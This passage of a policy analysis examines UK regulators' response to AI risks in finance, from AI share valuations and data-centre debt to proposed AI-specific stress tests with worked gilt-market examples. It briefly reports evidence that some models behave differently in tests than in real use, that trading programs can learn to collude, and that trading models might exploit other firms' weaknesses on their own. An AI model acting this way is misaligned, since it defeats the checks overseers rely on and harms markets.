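By November, conditions had moved away from the best case. The FPC reported that frontier AI had continued to advance, notably in agents and open-weight models. Better agents can carry out more of an attack without human help, and better open-weight models make that ability available to more people. The Bank of England said these developments were making cyber and operational risks "a more prominent threat to financial stability". The FCA's October warning suggests that firms were not adapting fast enough to compensate, though it does not prove that the worst case is likely.

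Since no firm can stop every attack, the FPC is also considering whether to expect more of firms' recovery plans. One option is for a bank to be able to rebuild a vital system from scratch on clean, isolated computers. Another is a stand-in facility that would provide a minimum service, such as basic payments, while the main system is down. Both would also help after a faulty patch or a supplier failure, so they would be useful even if AI-assisted attacks proved less damaging than the FPC fears. Business Quarter reports that the Bank is also updating CBEST, its programme of simulated attacks on individual firms, to reflect what attackers can now do. In December the authorities planned to rehearse how they would coordinate if several incidents involving frontier AI happened at once.

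## A fall in the value of AI companies

The committee recommended stress tests to prepare firms for "AI-driven market shocks", in the wording Breeden quoted in her April reply. The phrase would not normally cover a cyber-attack or a cloud outage, but it could mean at least three things. Trading systems could all sell at once and turn a modest fall into a crash. The value of AI companies could collapse because investors decide those companies will earn less than they had hoped. Or AI could take customers from other businesses, such as software makers, and cause losses for their shareholders and lenders.

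The committee's report lists the danger from AI trading systems but not that of a collapse in AI shares, which human fund managers could cause without using AI. At the October 2025 hearing, the MP Dame Harriett Baldwin asked Jonathan Hall of the FPC whether a severe correction in AI stocks outweighed the other risks they had discussed. According to the Treasury Committee transcript, Hall replied that people spent a lot of time on long-term hypothetical risks from using AI, but "the imminent potential risk is from valuations".

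Shares in AI companies tend to fall when the technology disappoints, while shares in the businesses it threatens, such as software companies, tend to fall when it succeeds. An investor who owns both therefore has some protection. But both could fall in a recession, if AI companies struggled to raise money while investors still feared AI's eventual effect on software.

### The case for high valuations

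According to the Bank of England, AI companies grew from about a quarter of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in 2022 to about half in June 2026. The S&P 500 accounts for about half the value of the world's shares. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, had risen 97% since January.

Hall told the committee that there was "something behind the rise in AI stocks", a very large increase in revenue. He said much of the rise came from higher profit forecasts, not just from investors paying more for each pound of profit. For example, if investors expect a company to earn £4 a share and pay 25 times that, the share price is £100. If expected profit doubles to £8 a share and they still pay 25 times, the price doubles to £200.

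Events in the first half of 2026 supported Hall's argument. AI companies reported good profits, and demand for computing power was strong enough that even older chips were in short supply. The technology also improved faster than many experts had expected. METR estimated that by the middle of the year the newest models had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 16 hours.

The argument relies on profit forecasts, which can be wrong. If investors in the example cut their forecast by a third, to £5.33, and become a little more cautious, paying 20 times profit instead of 25, the share price falls 47%, from £200 to £107. This happens even though the company is still expected to earn a third more than investors first forecast. AI companies can therefore be badly overpriced even when they are growing quickly.

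The FPC said investors could cut their forecasts if data centres cannot get enough electricity or chips, if businesses adopt AI slowly, if complex tasks for agents cost too much to run, or if competition passes most of the benefit to customers. The internet changed the economy about as much as its enthusiasts predicted, but the Nasdaq, the American share index with the most technology companies, lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002.

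By December 2025 American shares were close to their most expensive since that period, by the measures in the Bank of England's report that month. AI was only part of the reason. In July 2026 the FPC removed the 30 shares most affected by AI from one measure, which compares prices with past profits and interest rates, and the rest of the S&P 500 still looked about as expensive as at any time since 2007. Investors who sold AI shares might not find other American shares cheap.

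### From share prices to debt

UK share indices contain few AI companies, but many UK pension savers own American shares. A worker with £40,000 in a fund that tracks world share prices would have about £20,000 in the S&P 500, with half of that in AI companies. If American shares fell by 45%, the worker would lose about £9,000, even if shares elsewhere held steady. Many people in that position would spend less, and companies would find it harder to raise money.

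Losses on shares alone rarely cause banks to fail, because shareholders have no right to be repaid. The FPC judged that a fall in share prices by itself would be unlikely to threaten UK financial stability directly. The danger is greater when investors or companies have borrowed, and the FPC's warnings have increasingly been about debt.

In October 2025, the FPC first flagged the risk of a sharp fall in AI-related prices. Two months later, the Bank's report cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. AI companies would need outside finance for about half of it, and most of that would be debt. The main spenders are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five large technology companies known as "hyperscalers". In December 2025 analysts expected them to invest less than $600 billion in 2028, but by July 2026 the forecast was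 over $1 trillion.

At the end of 2025, the hyperscalers owed only 3% of the outstanding dollar debt of American companies with good credit ratings, but they issued over 15% of the new debt in the first months of 2026. AI borrowers made up 1% of a leading index of riskier American companies' bonds at the end of 2025, but 41% of new borrowing by such companies in the first half of 2026, excluding bonds that replaced old ones. The OECD estimates that AI's share of private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks) rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. The FPC said in July that the small stock of existing debt had contained the risk so far, but that this was "changing at pace".

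Most hyperscalers have little debt for their size and credit ratings of AA- or better, so a lender to Microsoft can reasonably expect to be repaid. Loans secured on a single data centre are riskier. If a company borrows $10 billion to build one and repays the loan evenly over 15 years, it still owes about $6.7 billion after five years. The building might then be worth only $4 billion if it cannot power or cool the latest chips. Whether the lender is repaid would depend on whether the tenant had a long lease and could still pay the rent.

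Some of the money also returns to the company that invested it. A chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it on chips from the same company. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of extra sales, its share price rises, and it can raise money more easily for the next investment. The developer may use the chips to build a profitable service, but if the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a major customer.

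Lenders may not know how much they could lose. A hyperscaler can have a separate company borrow the money for a data centre, then rent the building and guarantee some of the debt. The loan does not appear on the hyperscaler's balance sheet. A bank might lend to three such companies, and to a fund that has lent to a fourth, without realising that all four depend on the same tenant.

In November 2026 the Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It estimated that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments had passed $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It also expected their AI-related bond issues to more than double that year to over $305 billion. With chipmakers and data-centre operators included, the sector was borrowing more than the UK government. The Bank thought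 borrowing on this scale might be pushing up interest rates around the world, which would cost UK households and businesses money even if AI shares never fell.

### The software sell-off

Early in 2026, investors sold software shares, partly because news of rapid progress in AI made them doubt that customers would keep paying for some existing products. The FPC discussed the episode in its April record. Breeden told the committee that fears of disruption also affected private credit, where funds had lent more and more to software companies.

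Heavy debts make such companies vulnerable. Among the UK companies in the Bank's current study of private markets, the median borrower owes about six times its annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. At that ratio, a software company earning £10 million a year would owe £60 million and, at 9% interest, pay £5.4 million a year. If a cheaper AI product halved the company's earnings to £5 million, they would no longer cover the interest.

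The fund that made the loan may then come under pressure from its own investors. Most private credit funds do not allow withdrawals, but some American funds for wealthy individuals do, usually up to 5% of the fund each quarter. If investors ask to withdraw 15% of the fund, each gets only a third of what they asked for, so those who expect a queue have a reason to ask early. According to the Bank of England, withdrawal requests were high at several of these funds in the first half of 2026, and some funds limited payments. Fears about AI were one of several causes, which also included doubts about how carefully funds had chosen their borrowers.

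UK banks are exposed because they lend to private credit funds and to some of the same companies. By July the effect of these troubles on UK financial stability had been limited. But the software sell-off, in which the AI involved was working well, is the clearest case so far of AI causing losses in financial markets.

### How much damage a crash could do

In July 2026 the Bank's staff published a scenario that estimates how a large fall in AI valuations would affect the UK economy. Investors lose faith in AI's productivity and profits, and American shares fall by 45% over six quarters. The extra interest that companies pay compared with safe borrowers rises by 3.5 percentage points, and UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points. More expensive credit accounts for about half of the fall in output and lower share prices for about 36%, so a scenario that included only the fall in shares would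 leave out most of the lost output.

The staff found that UK banks had already passed tests with worse economic conditions. In the 2025 bank capital test, the banks' combined capital ratio fell from 14.5% to 11.0%, and none had to strengthen its capital position. This is good evidence that the banks could absorb the loan losses from an AI crash of the size in the staff's scenario, but weaker evidence about financial markets, because US and UK government bonds continued to trade normally in that scenario. The staff acknowledged that the consequences could have been more serious if those bond markets had come under pressure.

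An AI crash could lower the price of government bonds in two ways. Investors expect AI to raise economic growth and make government debts easier to repay, so if AI disappoints them, they could demand higher interest from governments. Many hedge funds also hold both shares and UK government bonds (gilts), and a fund that lost heavily on AI shares might have to sell gilts to repay its lenders. Hedge funds' borrowing from the banks that finance their share trading had risen by around 40% in the year to mid-2026.

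Some investment funds borrow to multiply the daily return on shares, and their rules make a fall in prices worse even when no AI is involved. Suppose a fund promises twice the daily return and has $100 million from investors. It borrows another $100 million and holds $200 million of shares. If prices drop 10%, the shares are worth $180 million and the investors' stake is $80 million. The fund must then sell $20 million of shares that day, while prices are falling, to bring its holdings back to twice the stake. American funds of this kind held about $200 billion, compared with $15 trillion in ordinary exchange-traded share funds, but they had grown quickly, especially those holding AI shares.

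Markets had a smaller fall of this kind in November 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5%, to nearly 12% below its October record, after Democratic gains in the US midterm elections raised fears of tougher scrutiny of AI and data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). The fall also reached the debt market, where the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, hit a record, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Later that month, companies in the index lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week, then recovered part of it.

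The FPC found that hedge funds had amplified some of these moves by cutting their borrowing, but that the effect on other markets was limited. That is encouraging, though the fall was much smaller than the 45% in the staff's scenario. Lenders also tend to lose money more slowly than shareholders, since a borrower may keep paying interest for months after its share price collapses.

### The private-markets exercise

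The Bank of England's second system-wide exercise, which began in December 2025, covers private credit and private equity. Private equity funds buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money. The exercise has 46 voluntary participants, including the investment firms Blackstone and KKR, large banks, insurers and pension schemes, according to the Bank. The fund managers taking part account for about a third of recent private equity buyouts in the UK and half of private lending to UK companies.

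The Bank first collected information on more than 520 UK companies that these managers own or lend to. On 19 June 2026 it sent the participants a five-year scenario, which it describes in *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026). Like the first exercise, this one has two rounds and no pass mark.

| | Staff scenario of an AI crash | Private-markets exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Investors lose faith in AI's profits | Global trade breaks down and energy prices rise |
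| Fall in US shares | 45% over six quarters | About 35% in the first year |
| Fall in UK output | 2.2 percentage points | 4% |
| Who works out the effects | Bank staff | 46 firms, in two rounds |

AI makes the recession worse in the private-markets scenario but does not cause it. Fear of future disruption by AI lowers the value of software and services companies, particularly those with little to protect them from competition. Expensive energy and a shortage of hardware also slow the development of new AI models, so AI helps the economy less and the recovery is slow. UK technology shares fall by 50%, but so do shares in industrial, property and financial companies. It will therefore be hard to tell from the results how much of the damage comes from AI, unless the Bank reruns the scenario without the AI element.

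A House of Lords committee asked the Bank to speed up the exercise, but Governor Andrew Bailey declined, according to City AM's *Bank of England rebuffs calls to speed up ‘shadow banking’ stress test*. In his *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes*, Bailey explained that the Bank needed the second round to see how firms' reactions could amplify a shock, and had to limit the burden on participants. The Bank planned to publish interim findings later in 2026 and the final report in the first half of 2027.

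The exercise should provide useful evidence about lending to businesses that AI may undercut. It will show whether funds give struggling software companies more time to pay and whether banks stop lending to the funds. Half of the private loans in the study fall due by 2030, the last year of the scenario, so the firms will also have to say which borrowers they would refuse to refinance.

The exercise will provide much less evidence about the three risks in the committee's report. The published scenario doesn't include the failure of a cloud provider or a cyberattack on a bank. The Bank of England wants to know whether participants behave alike under stress, but they are managers making decisions about loans over several years, so their answers will provide little evidence about trading programs that react within seconds.

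The exercise also leaves out much of the AI boom. It does not focus on infrastructure, commercial property or venture capital, which include many data centres and young AI companies. It concentrates on finance for UK companies, while the largest AI borrowers are American. UK assets make up about 20% of the holdings of the funds in the study, on average, so a fund could report modest UK losses while facing serious losses on American data centres.

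## How an AI-specific stress test could be designed

The private-markets exercise will leave the committee's three risks largely untested, and the committee did not describe a test that would cover them. But the Bank had already published some ideas, and Jonathan Hall of the FPC gave the MPs another at their October 2025 hearing.

### What the Bank had already suggested

In *Engaging with the machine*, a speech in Hong Kong three months before the committee opened its inquiry, Breeden (2024) proposed using stress tests to learn how the trading models of banks and other firms could affect one another. Regulators would study each model's "reaction function" (how it responds to events such as a sharp fall in prices) and its "objective function" (the goal its developers trained it to pursue). A model trained only to make a profit might learn that it earns more in a crash and trade in ways that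 deepen one. Breeden wanted regulators to use the results to decide where to intervene. In that year's survey, 11% of firms were using AI for algorithmic trading and another 9% planned to within three years.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, an FPC paper from April 2025, lists two kinds of test among the ways the FPC might monitor AI in future. One is a system-wide exercise on AI-related risks, which could itself use AI. The other is an operational stress test of threats that AI makes possible. The FPC gave no dates and said its choice would depend on how the risks developed. Nine months later, the MPs called for AI-specific tests, which the Bank had already listed as an option.

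Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reports that Bank officials also planned to work through a scenario in which AI destroys large numbers of jobs and businesses, and to consider adding it to the tests of bank capital. The current method could handle this scenario, because banks' losses would come from unpaid loans. The committee's three risks are harder to fit into existing tests.

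### Four possible tests

| Test | Scenario | Who takes part | What the regulator measures | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market fall | Bad news lowers prices and many AI systems sell at once | Trading firms, funds, banks, pension schemes, clearing houses | How much AI adds to the fall, and who runs short of cash | Failures of payments and other services |
| Loss of a supplier | A major AI or cloud company is offline for three days | Banks, insurers, payment systems, the supplier | Payments completed on time, and backups that fail too | Market reactions |
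| Attacks on several firms | Attackers use AI to exploit one flaw at five banks in two days | Banks, payment systems, software suppliers, cyber authorities | How long vital services are down, and whether there is enough outside help | Whether the attackers could really have got in |
| Adversarial test | A program searches for conditions that make one model fail | One firm at a time | The mildest plausible conditions that cause a serious loss | Effects of one firm's model on another's |

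A market fall would suit the Bank of England's system-wide exercises, and the supplier and attack scenarios would suit its cyber and operational test. The adversarial test fits none of the categories on the Bank's *Stress testing* page. It is closer to the checks that FCA rules already require firms to make on trading algorithms.

**Loss of a supplier.** The scenario could begin at 9 a.m. on the last working day of the month, when many employers pay wages. A foundation model that several banks use, directly or through other companies' software, stops responding. The FPC's paper warns that such an outage could leave many firms unable to make urgent payments if they relied heavily on these models.

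Suppose one bank's AI normally reviews 20,000 suspicious payments a day. The bank has 50 trained staff who can each review 80 a day, so without the AI they could review only 4,000. The bank could hold the other 16,000, which would hurt the people waiting for the money, or release them unchecked and let some fraud through. A regulator would collect these decisions from every bank and work out how many payments would not be completed by the end of the day. It would also ask which suppliers each backup depends on.

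A second version of the test could measure how long firms take to discover that a model is making errors. After a faulty update, for example, a model might keep running but approve payments it should have stopped, which would be harder to notice than a complete outage.

The industry has already rehearsed part of an AI-specific stress test. In October 2026 the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group simulated disruption at a global cloud provider, according to Business Quarter. To turn such a rehearsal into a stress test, regulators would have to set a limit on acceptable damage and collect comparable figures from each firm.

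In a scenario where several firms are attacked, AI matters mainly because it increases the number of banks that attackers could reach in the same week. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden said authorities should treat simultaneous disruption at many firms as more likely than before and improve their tools for testing it.

A recovery plan that would work for one bank can fail when five banks need help at once. If all five rely on the same security company with six response teams, and each bank needs two teams, two banks get no help. The test could also show whether healthy banks could stand in for damaged ones. Breeden cited Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, launched in 2022, as an example of a system where one institution can take over another's basic functions.

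In another version, attackers would imitate banks' customers and leave the banks' systems intact. The Bank of England says an industry taskforce has been working on scenarios in which criminals use generative AI to get past identity checks at scale. A bank that could no longer verify customers by voice or face might have to suspend telephone and online services.

Hall suggested **adversarial tests** to the Treasury Committee as a way to find hidden flaws in a model. The tester first defines a failure, such as a loss above a certain size. A program then varies the market conditions, keeps the changes that bring the model closer to failure, and repeats this many thousands of times. The tester also has to limit the search to plausible conditions, so that it doesn't return failures that occur only in unrealistic ones, such as interest rates of 4,000%.

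For example, a model might buy £1 billion of gilts and bet against £1 billion of German government bonds, on the assumption that the two move together. A conventional test in which both fall by 5% would show no problem, because the gain on one cancels the loss on the other. An adversarial search would find that the firm loses £40 million if gilts fall by 2% while German bonds rise by 2%. These price moves are smaller, but they break the assumption behind the trade.

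David Geale of the FCA told MPs that he would not expect his supervisors to examine individual models, because "They are not coders". Firms or outside specialists would therefore probably run the search for dangerous conditions, to a standard that the regulators set. If searches at several firms found the same conditions, the regulators could use them as the scenario for a test of the whole market.

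### Asking managers or running the models

The market test is the hardest of the four to design. In the Bank's first system-wide exercise, managers said what their firms would do in the scenario. A manager whose firm uses AI to trade can describe the limits on the model, such as the largest position it may hold, but may not know what the model would do within those limits.

The firm's experience with the model may not help much. Neural networks, which the FPC discusses in its paper, are a type of machine learning whose workings are difficult for people to follow. Many markets have too little good data to train them thoroughly, and they can then behave unexpectedly when conditions differ from those in the training data. A severe stress scenario is unusual by design, so managers are likely to know least about how their models behave in the conditions a regulator wants to test.

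Alternatively, a regulator could put the models in a simulated market. The simulator sends each model prices and news, and each model sends back buy or sell orders. The simulator matches the orders, calculates the new price and sends it to all the models, which respond again. By repeating this, the regulator can see whether one firm's sales trigger another's, without having to predict it.

An agent-based model simulates many separate decision-makers. *Agent based modeling at central banks* (Borsos, Carro, Glielmo and colleagues, 2025) reviews how central banks have used these models, including to study households and financial institutions. In most such models, each participant follows rules researchers wrote. Replacing some of those participants with AI systems is newer. *TwinMarket Financial AI Simulation*, an academic project by FreedomIntelligence, simulates a market in which language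 models run the investors, and each investor has its own beliefs and goals. FreedomIntelligence offers the simulator for testing policies.

An academic simulator of this kind shows how language models behave when researchers ask them to act as investors. The results are useful if firms adopt the same models with similar instructions. They are much less informative about trading firms and hedge funds that build their own systems, which the FPC found to be the usual practice, so the regulator needs those firms' own models to test how they would behave.

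Firms will not want to hand over the code for their profitable trading models. They may be able to avoid this by keeping the models on their own computers and connecting them to the regulator's simulator, which would receive only the models' orders. The simulator would have to supply all the data each model normally uses, perhaps including news, other traders' orders and prices in a dozen related markets. If any of it were missing, the model might behave strangely for reasons that would never arise in real trading.

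The simulator would also have to be realistic in markets where data is scarce. Good data is plentiful for shares, currencies and exchange-traded derivatives, but corporate bonds trade much less often, so a simulator of that market would rest on weaker evidence about how far sales move prices. AI models are also more likely to behave unexpectedly in markets with little data.

Language models are trained on text about past crises, so in a replay of the 2022 gilt crisis, a model may buy gilts because that text describes the Bank of England's intervention. The regulator should therefore invent its scenarios rather than copy them from history. Breeden also noted evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. The regulator could partly check for this by comparing a model's simulated trades with its recorded trades on ordinary days, but this would not show whether the model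 would behave as simulated in a crisis that has never happened.

The simulation should probably begin weeks before the shock, so that the regulator can see whether the models help to inflate prices beforehand. Koranyi and Canepa quote Itay Goldstein, who helped show that trading programs can learn to collude, as saying that such programs can also end up "creating bubbles leading to crashes".

A test that runs firms' models would still need answers from their managers, because people can switch a model off, lend to a struggling fund or decide that prices have fallen far enough to buy. A regulator could run the models first, show each firm what its own model did, and ask when its managers would have stepped in. It could then add the answers to the simulator and run it again.

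### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a regulator tests 20 funds whose AI models trade gilts, together with the banks that buy from them and the pension schemes that have borrowed against gilts. In the test scenario, an unexpected inflation figure lowers gilt prices by 3% within an hour.

The banks can comfortably buy £6 billion of gilts. Up to that amount, each £1 billion of sales lowers the price by half a percentage point, and beyond it by a full point. For every point the price falls, the pension schemes must pay £0.5 billion in margin calls. They have £2.5 billion in cash and sell gilts to raise anything more.

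The regulator first asks the funds' managers what they would do, and then runs the funds' models.

| Stage | Using managers' answers | Running the models |
|---|---|---|
| Initial fall in price | 3% | 3% |
| Funds' first sales | £2bn | £6bn |
| Total fall so far | 4% | 6% |
| Margin calls on pension schemes so far | £2bn | £3bn |
| Pension schemes' forced sales | None | £1bn |
| Total fall so far | 4% | 7% |
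| Funds' second sales | None | £2bn |
| Pension schemes' further forced sales | None | £2bn |
| Final fall | 4% | 11% |

The managers expect to sell £2 billion, which the banks can absorb. The pension schemes have enough cash for the margin calls, and the selling stops.

The models sell three times as much and use up all of the banks' capacity. The pension schemes are now £0.5 billion short of cash. They sell that amount of gilts, which lowers the price by another half a point and causes £0.25 billion of new margin calls. Each further round of sales is half the size of the one before, so their sales eventually total £1 billion. The total fall is now 7%, and at that level the funds' models start selling again, which causes more margin calls and another £2 billion of forced sales.

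If the regulator had only asked the managers, it would have concluded that the pension schemes held enough cash. With the models' results, it can look for the cheapest way to prevent the second half of the fall. If the pension schemes held £3.5 billion instead of £2.5 billion, they could pay the margin calls after the first wave without selling anything. The fall would stop at 6%, before the point at which the models sell again, so in this example the extra £1 billion of cash would prevent £5 billion of sales.

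The regulator can also measure how much of the damage comes from AI by replacing the funds' models with simple programs that follow fixed rules. If those programs sold £3 billion, the gilt price would fall by 4.5% and the pension schemes would have more cash than they needed. AI would then account for 6.5 percentage points of the 11% fall. Without that comparison, the regulator could not tell whether AI had made the damage worse.

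### Objections

There has never been an AI-driven market crash, so the regulator has to assume the test's numbers. In the worked example, if each £1 billion of sales beyond the banks' capacity lowers the price by 1.5 points instead of 1, and the models sell the same amounts as before, the final fall is 21% instead of 11%. The regulator should therefore not treat either figure as a forecast. But with the extra £1 billion of cash, the fall stops at 6% in both cases. A test with uncertain numbers can still support a decision if the regulator tries a wide range of assumptions and relies only on conclusions that hold under all of them.

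Models may also change faster than regulators can test them. The Bank's first system-wide exercise took well over a year, and a firm could retrain its trading model many times in that period. Tom Mutton of the Bank told MPs that knowing when a model has changed was one of the most difficult parts of controlling it. A simulator would help, because most of its cost is in building it, and firms could reconnect their models after each major change. Some findings, such as how much banks can buy before prices fall sharply, would still hold after a particular model was replaced. The problem remains serious for models that keep learning while they trade, since a firm can test only a copy, and the live version soon differs from it.

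Hedge funds and AI developers are a more practical difficulty, because many are based abroad or outside financial regulation. Hedge funds did take part in the first system-wide exercise, but a fund whose model behaves badly has good reason to decline. For missing funds, the regulators could use data from the banks that lend to them and test a range of assumptions about how they would trade. They can study a commercial language model by paying for access, though this would not tell them what changes the developer plans. In her Hong Kong speech, Breeden said that some requirements might have to apply directly to model suppliers if firms came to use outside models heavily for trading or assessing risk.

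A common test could cause herding. If the regulators set a pass mark and used the same scenario every year, firms would adjust their models to do well in it, and models that used to differ might start to respond similarly. This is a good reason not to have a pass mark for the market test. The regulators could also run dozens of scenarios, keep them secret until the day, and report how similar the firms' responses were. If a firm learned that 15 competitors would sell at the same moment, it would have a reason to change its own plans, but if all of them made the same change, they would still be acting alike.

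Publishing the results carries risks too. They could show an attacker which shared program would disable the most banks if it failed, and customers might leave a bank that did badly. The results of a market test could be just as sensitive. If a regulator announced that models start selling again once gilts have fallen by 7%, a hedge fund could bet on a fall and try to cause one that large. The FPC has warned that advanced trading models might find and exploit such weaknesses in other firms' strategies by themselves.

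The Bank already publishes the common findings of its cyber tests without naming firms, and could do the same here. For example, it could say that forced sales by pension schemes made the fall worse, but leave out the level at which those sales began. MPs and the public would then have to take more on trust. The Treasury Committee could ask to see the details in private, so that someone outside the Bank could check whether the test was serious.

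The last objection is that the work would take staff and money from other tests, at the Bank and at the firms. This applies most to the market simulator, which would be new and expensive, while few firms yet let AI trade by itself. It applies much less to the supplier and attack scenarios, which the Bank could add to operational tests it already runs. The simulator could start with one market and a handful of the heaviest users of AI. Waiting until AI trading is common would save money now, but the regulators would then be building their first simulator when they most needed its results.

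### Practice in other countries

No authority outside the UK appears to have published results from a stress test of how AI trading systems would behave together in a crisis. Yellow's *Lagarde Urges Nuclear-Style AI Treaty After 109-Bank ECB Test* reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) tested 109 banks against a severe AI-powered cyber-attack. This is probably a confused account of the ECB's 2024 cyber test, which covered the same number of banks. In that test, the banks had to recover after an attack damaged the databases of their main systems, and the scenario did not depend on AI. The ECB has since published research on AI, including a chapter on AI and cyber risk in its November 2026 review, but this research did not test banks.

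The Financial Stability Board, which Bailey chairs, has focused on monitoring how firms adopt AI and on how they should manage it. In June 2026 it consulted on sound practices for responsible adoption, as Breeden noted in her speech that month. Those practices would apply to each firm separately.

Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada have proposed going further by linking the authorities' AI systems directly to those of private firms. A regulator could then present a hypothetical shock to a firm's AI and see its response straight away, instead of waiting months for managers to fill in a questionnaire. The links would require firms' agreement or new legal powers. They would also need strong security, because anyone who broke into them could learn how a large part of the market would trade.

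Project Logos, a simulated market that the Bank of England is building with the Bundesbank and the BIS, is the closest thing to a market test now under way. The partners plan to produce a proof of concept and a report, according to the BIS, and want central banks to be able to reuse the simulator. It does not include private firms' own trading systems, so a regulator would have to extend it considerably before using it as a stress test.

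International cooperation would make such a test more useful, because the same trading firms operate in London, New York and Frankfurt. Fitzgerald (2026), in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, reports that Bailey told the G20 in August that the risks from frontier AI "will not respect national borders". A UK simulation could show a fund selling gilts, but it might not show that the fund needed the cash because its models' trades in American shares had lost money.

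## The charge of "wait and see" and the regulators' answer

By January 2026, the authorities had run no AI-specific stress test. The committee said this was because they were waiting to see what AI would do. The authorities denied it, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as waiting.

The committee's case comes to four claims and a conclusion:

1. UK financial firms use AI widely.
2. AI could start a financial shock, spread it or make it worse.
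3. No stress test covers that possibility.
4. Monitoring firms and applying existing rules do not make up for the missing tests.
5. The authorities are therefore exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm.

The regulators hardly dispute the first three claims. They do dispute the fourth, and with it the conclusion.

### What wide use proves

The finding that three-quarters of firms used AI does not show how much would go wrong without it, because a firm counts as a user whether its AI summarises meetings or decides who gets a mortgage.

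Tom Mutton of the Bank told MPs in October 2025 that firms considered roughly 70% of their AI workloads low-impact, according to the Treasury Committee transcript. This is slightly higher than the 62% in the 2024 survey. His examples were checks on customers' identities and on money laundering. A bank may reasonably rate its identity checks as minor, because a customer it cannot verify can go to another bank. But if most large banks use the same model for these checks and it fails, the customer may have nowhere else to go. Firms rate their systems one at a time, so the ratings don't capture harm that arises only when many firms lose the same tool.

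Mutton also expected AI's role to grow. He said it would be appropriate for firms to start using AI in more important work, provided they understood it and the right regulation was in place. The regulators therefore cannot rely for long on AI being used mostly for minor work.

He was less clear about how well firms understand their AI. Early in the hearing he said that only 34% of managements felt they had a full grasp of their models. Later he said that 34% of institutions lacked a full understanding, implying that about two-thirds had one. The later statement must be wrong, because 46% of firms told the regulators that they only partially understood their AI, and it could have given MPs far too favourable an impression.

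So the committee's first claim is true but supports little by itself. The committee would have had a stronger case if it had asked which vital services the failure of a particular AI system would stop, and at how many firms, but nobody had collected that information.

### Whether AI could make a shock worse

The Bank agrees that it could. In her reply to the committee, Breeden listed the four areas the FPC watches: AI in the main decisions of banks and insurers, AI in financial markets, failures at AI suppliers, and cyber-attacks. The last three are the same risks the committee identified. Jonathan Hall of the FPC told MPs that these were still "hypothetical future worlds", but he did not say they were implausible.

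Two episodes in the gilt market suggest how much the speed of selling adds to the danger. In the autumn of 2022, insurers and pension funds sold gilts so quickly that the Bank of England had to step in. In the spring of 2026, after a conflict began in the Middle East, hedge funds sold about twice as much by value, according to the Bank, but the market kept working. The 2022 sales took place within a week and the 2026 sales over a month, so the weekly pace in 2022 was about twice as high, or more than three times as high after adjusting for how sensitive the gilts were to interest rates.

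The Bank's account of these episodes does not involve AI. But if AI led funds to sell in a week what they sold over a month in 2026, the market might be unable to absorb it. Besides the slower pace of selling in 2026, other investors were willing and able to buy, and the LDI funds at the centre of the 2022 crisis had larger reserves because regulators had required them. The episodes support the committee's claim that AI could amplify a shock, but they do not show how likely that is.

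### Whether any test covered it

The committee was right that no stress test specifically addressed AI when it reported, and Breeden did not dispute this. She agreed that stress tests were valuable for understanding AI, citing her October 2024 speech and Hall's evidence to the committee. By January 2026 the Bank had therefore been considering such tests for 15 months without running one.

Banks could have filled some of the gap with their own tests, but many seem not to have. KPMG (2026) reports that more than nine in ten banking executives said they could withstand a large-scale AI disruption. Around half had run only one scenario test for such an event, and more than a quarter had run none. If the same executives answered both questions, at least 15% were confident without having run a test. KPMG sells advice on this kind of risk, so it has an interest in finding banks unprepared. However,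 the result fits the Bank's first system-wide exercise, in which many fund managers counted on loans that no participating bank would have made.

### The replies of April 2026

The Bank wrote to the committee about its response on 16 March, according to the Treasury Committee, and sent the response on 1 April. The committee published it on 16 April with the replies from HM Treasury and the FCA. Wiles reports in *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* that all three bodies rejected the "wait and see" label.

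HM Treasury said it supported the safe adoption of AI, not adoption at any cost. It disputed that the regulatory framework was ineffective.

The Bank's reply mostly lists what it had already done. In 2022 it published a discussion paper with the FCA on how existing rules apply to AI. In 2023 it issued principles for how banks should manage the risks of their models, including AI. It had since set up the AI Consortium with the FCA and made AI a supervisory priority for 2026. It had also held three roundtables with banks and insurers and two sessions with chief risk officers. It co-chairs the industry group that agreed how AI suppliers and financial firms should divide responsibility for security.

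The FCA replied that its rules on consumer protection, governance and firms' internal controls already covered AI. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the FCA pointed to its talks with industry and to its "Supercharged Sandbox", where firms can experiment with AI using computing power and data that the FCA provides. The FCA said the UK needed a system-wide response to cyber-attacks and that it was looking for new ways to contribute.

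The committee addressed its stress-test recommendation to the FCA as well as the Bank. Regulation Tomorrow and Wiles both summarised the FCA's reply, and neither mentioned stress testing. They may have left something out, but a promise to run a test would have been the most newsworthy part of the reply. The FCA has since joined the Bank in publishing statements and draft guidance on cyber resilience, none of which is a stress test.

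The Chancellor and other ministers were also pressing the Bank about AI. On 28 January, eight days after the committee reported, they asked the Bank to publish a plan for enabling safe AI innovation. They wanted to agree a timeline in the first half of 2026, followed by annual reports on how regulation had enabled innovation and growth from AI. Breeden and Woods (2026) answered them on 1 April, the same day the Bank replied to the committee. (Sam Woods ran the PRA.) The committee had not attached a timetable or annual reports to its request for stress tests. Hall had told the committee in October that the government's enthusiasm for AI did not change his mandate, but officials with limited time still have a reason to start with the ministers' request, because it has dates.

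### Whether existing rules are enough

City AM quoted Jessica Rusu of the FCA as saying the regulator's rules had "enough regulatory bite" for AI. At the October hearing, however, she said she "would not forecast" that the FCA would never need new regulation.

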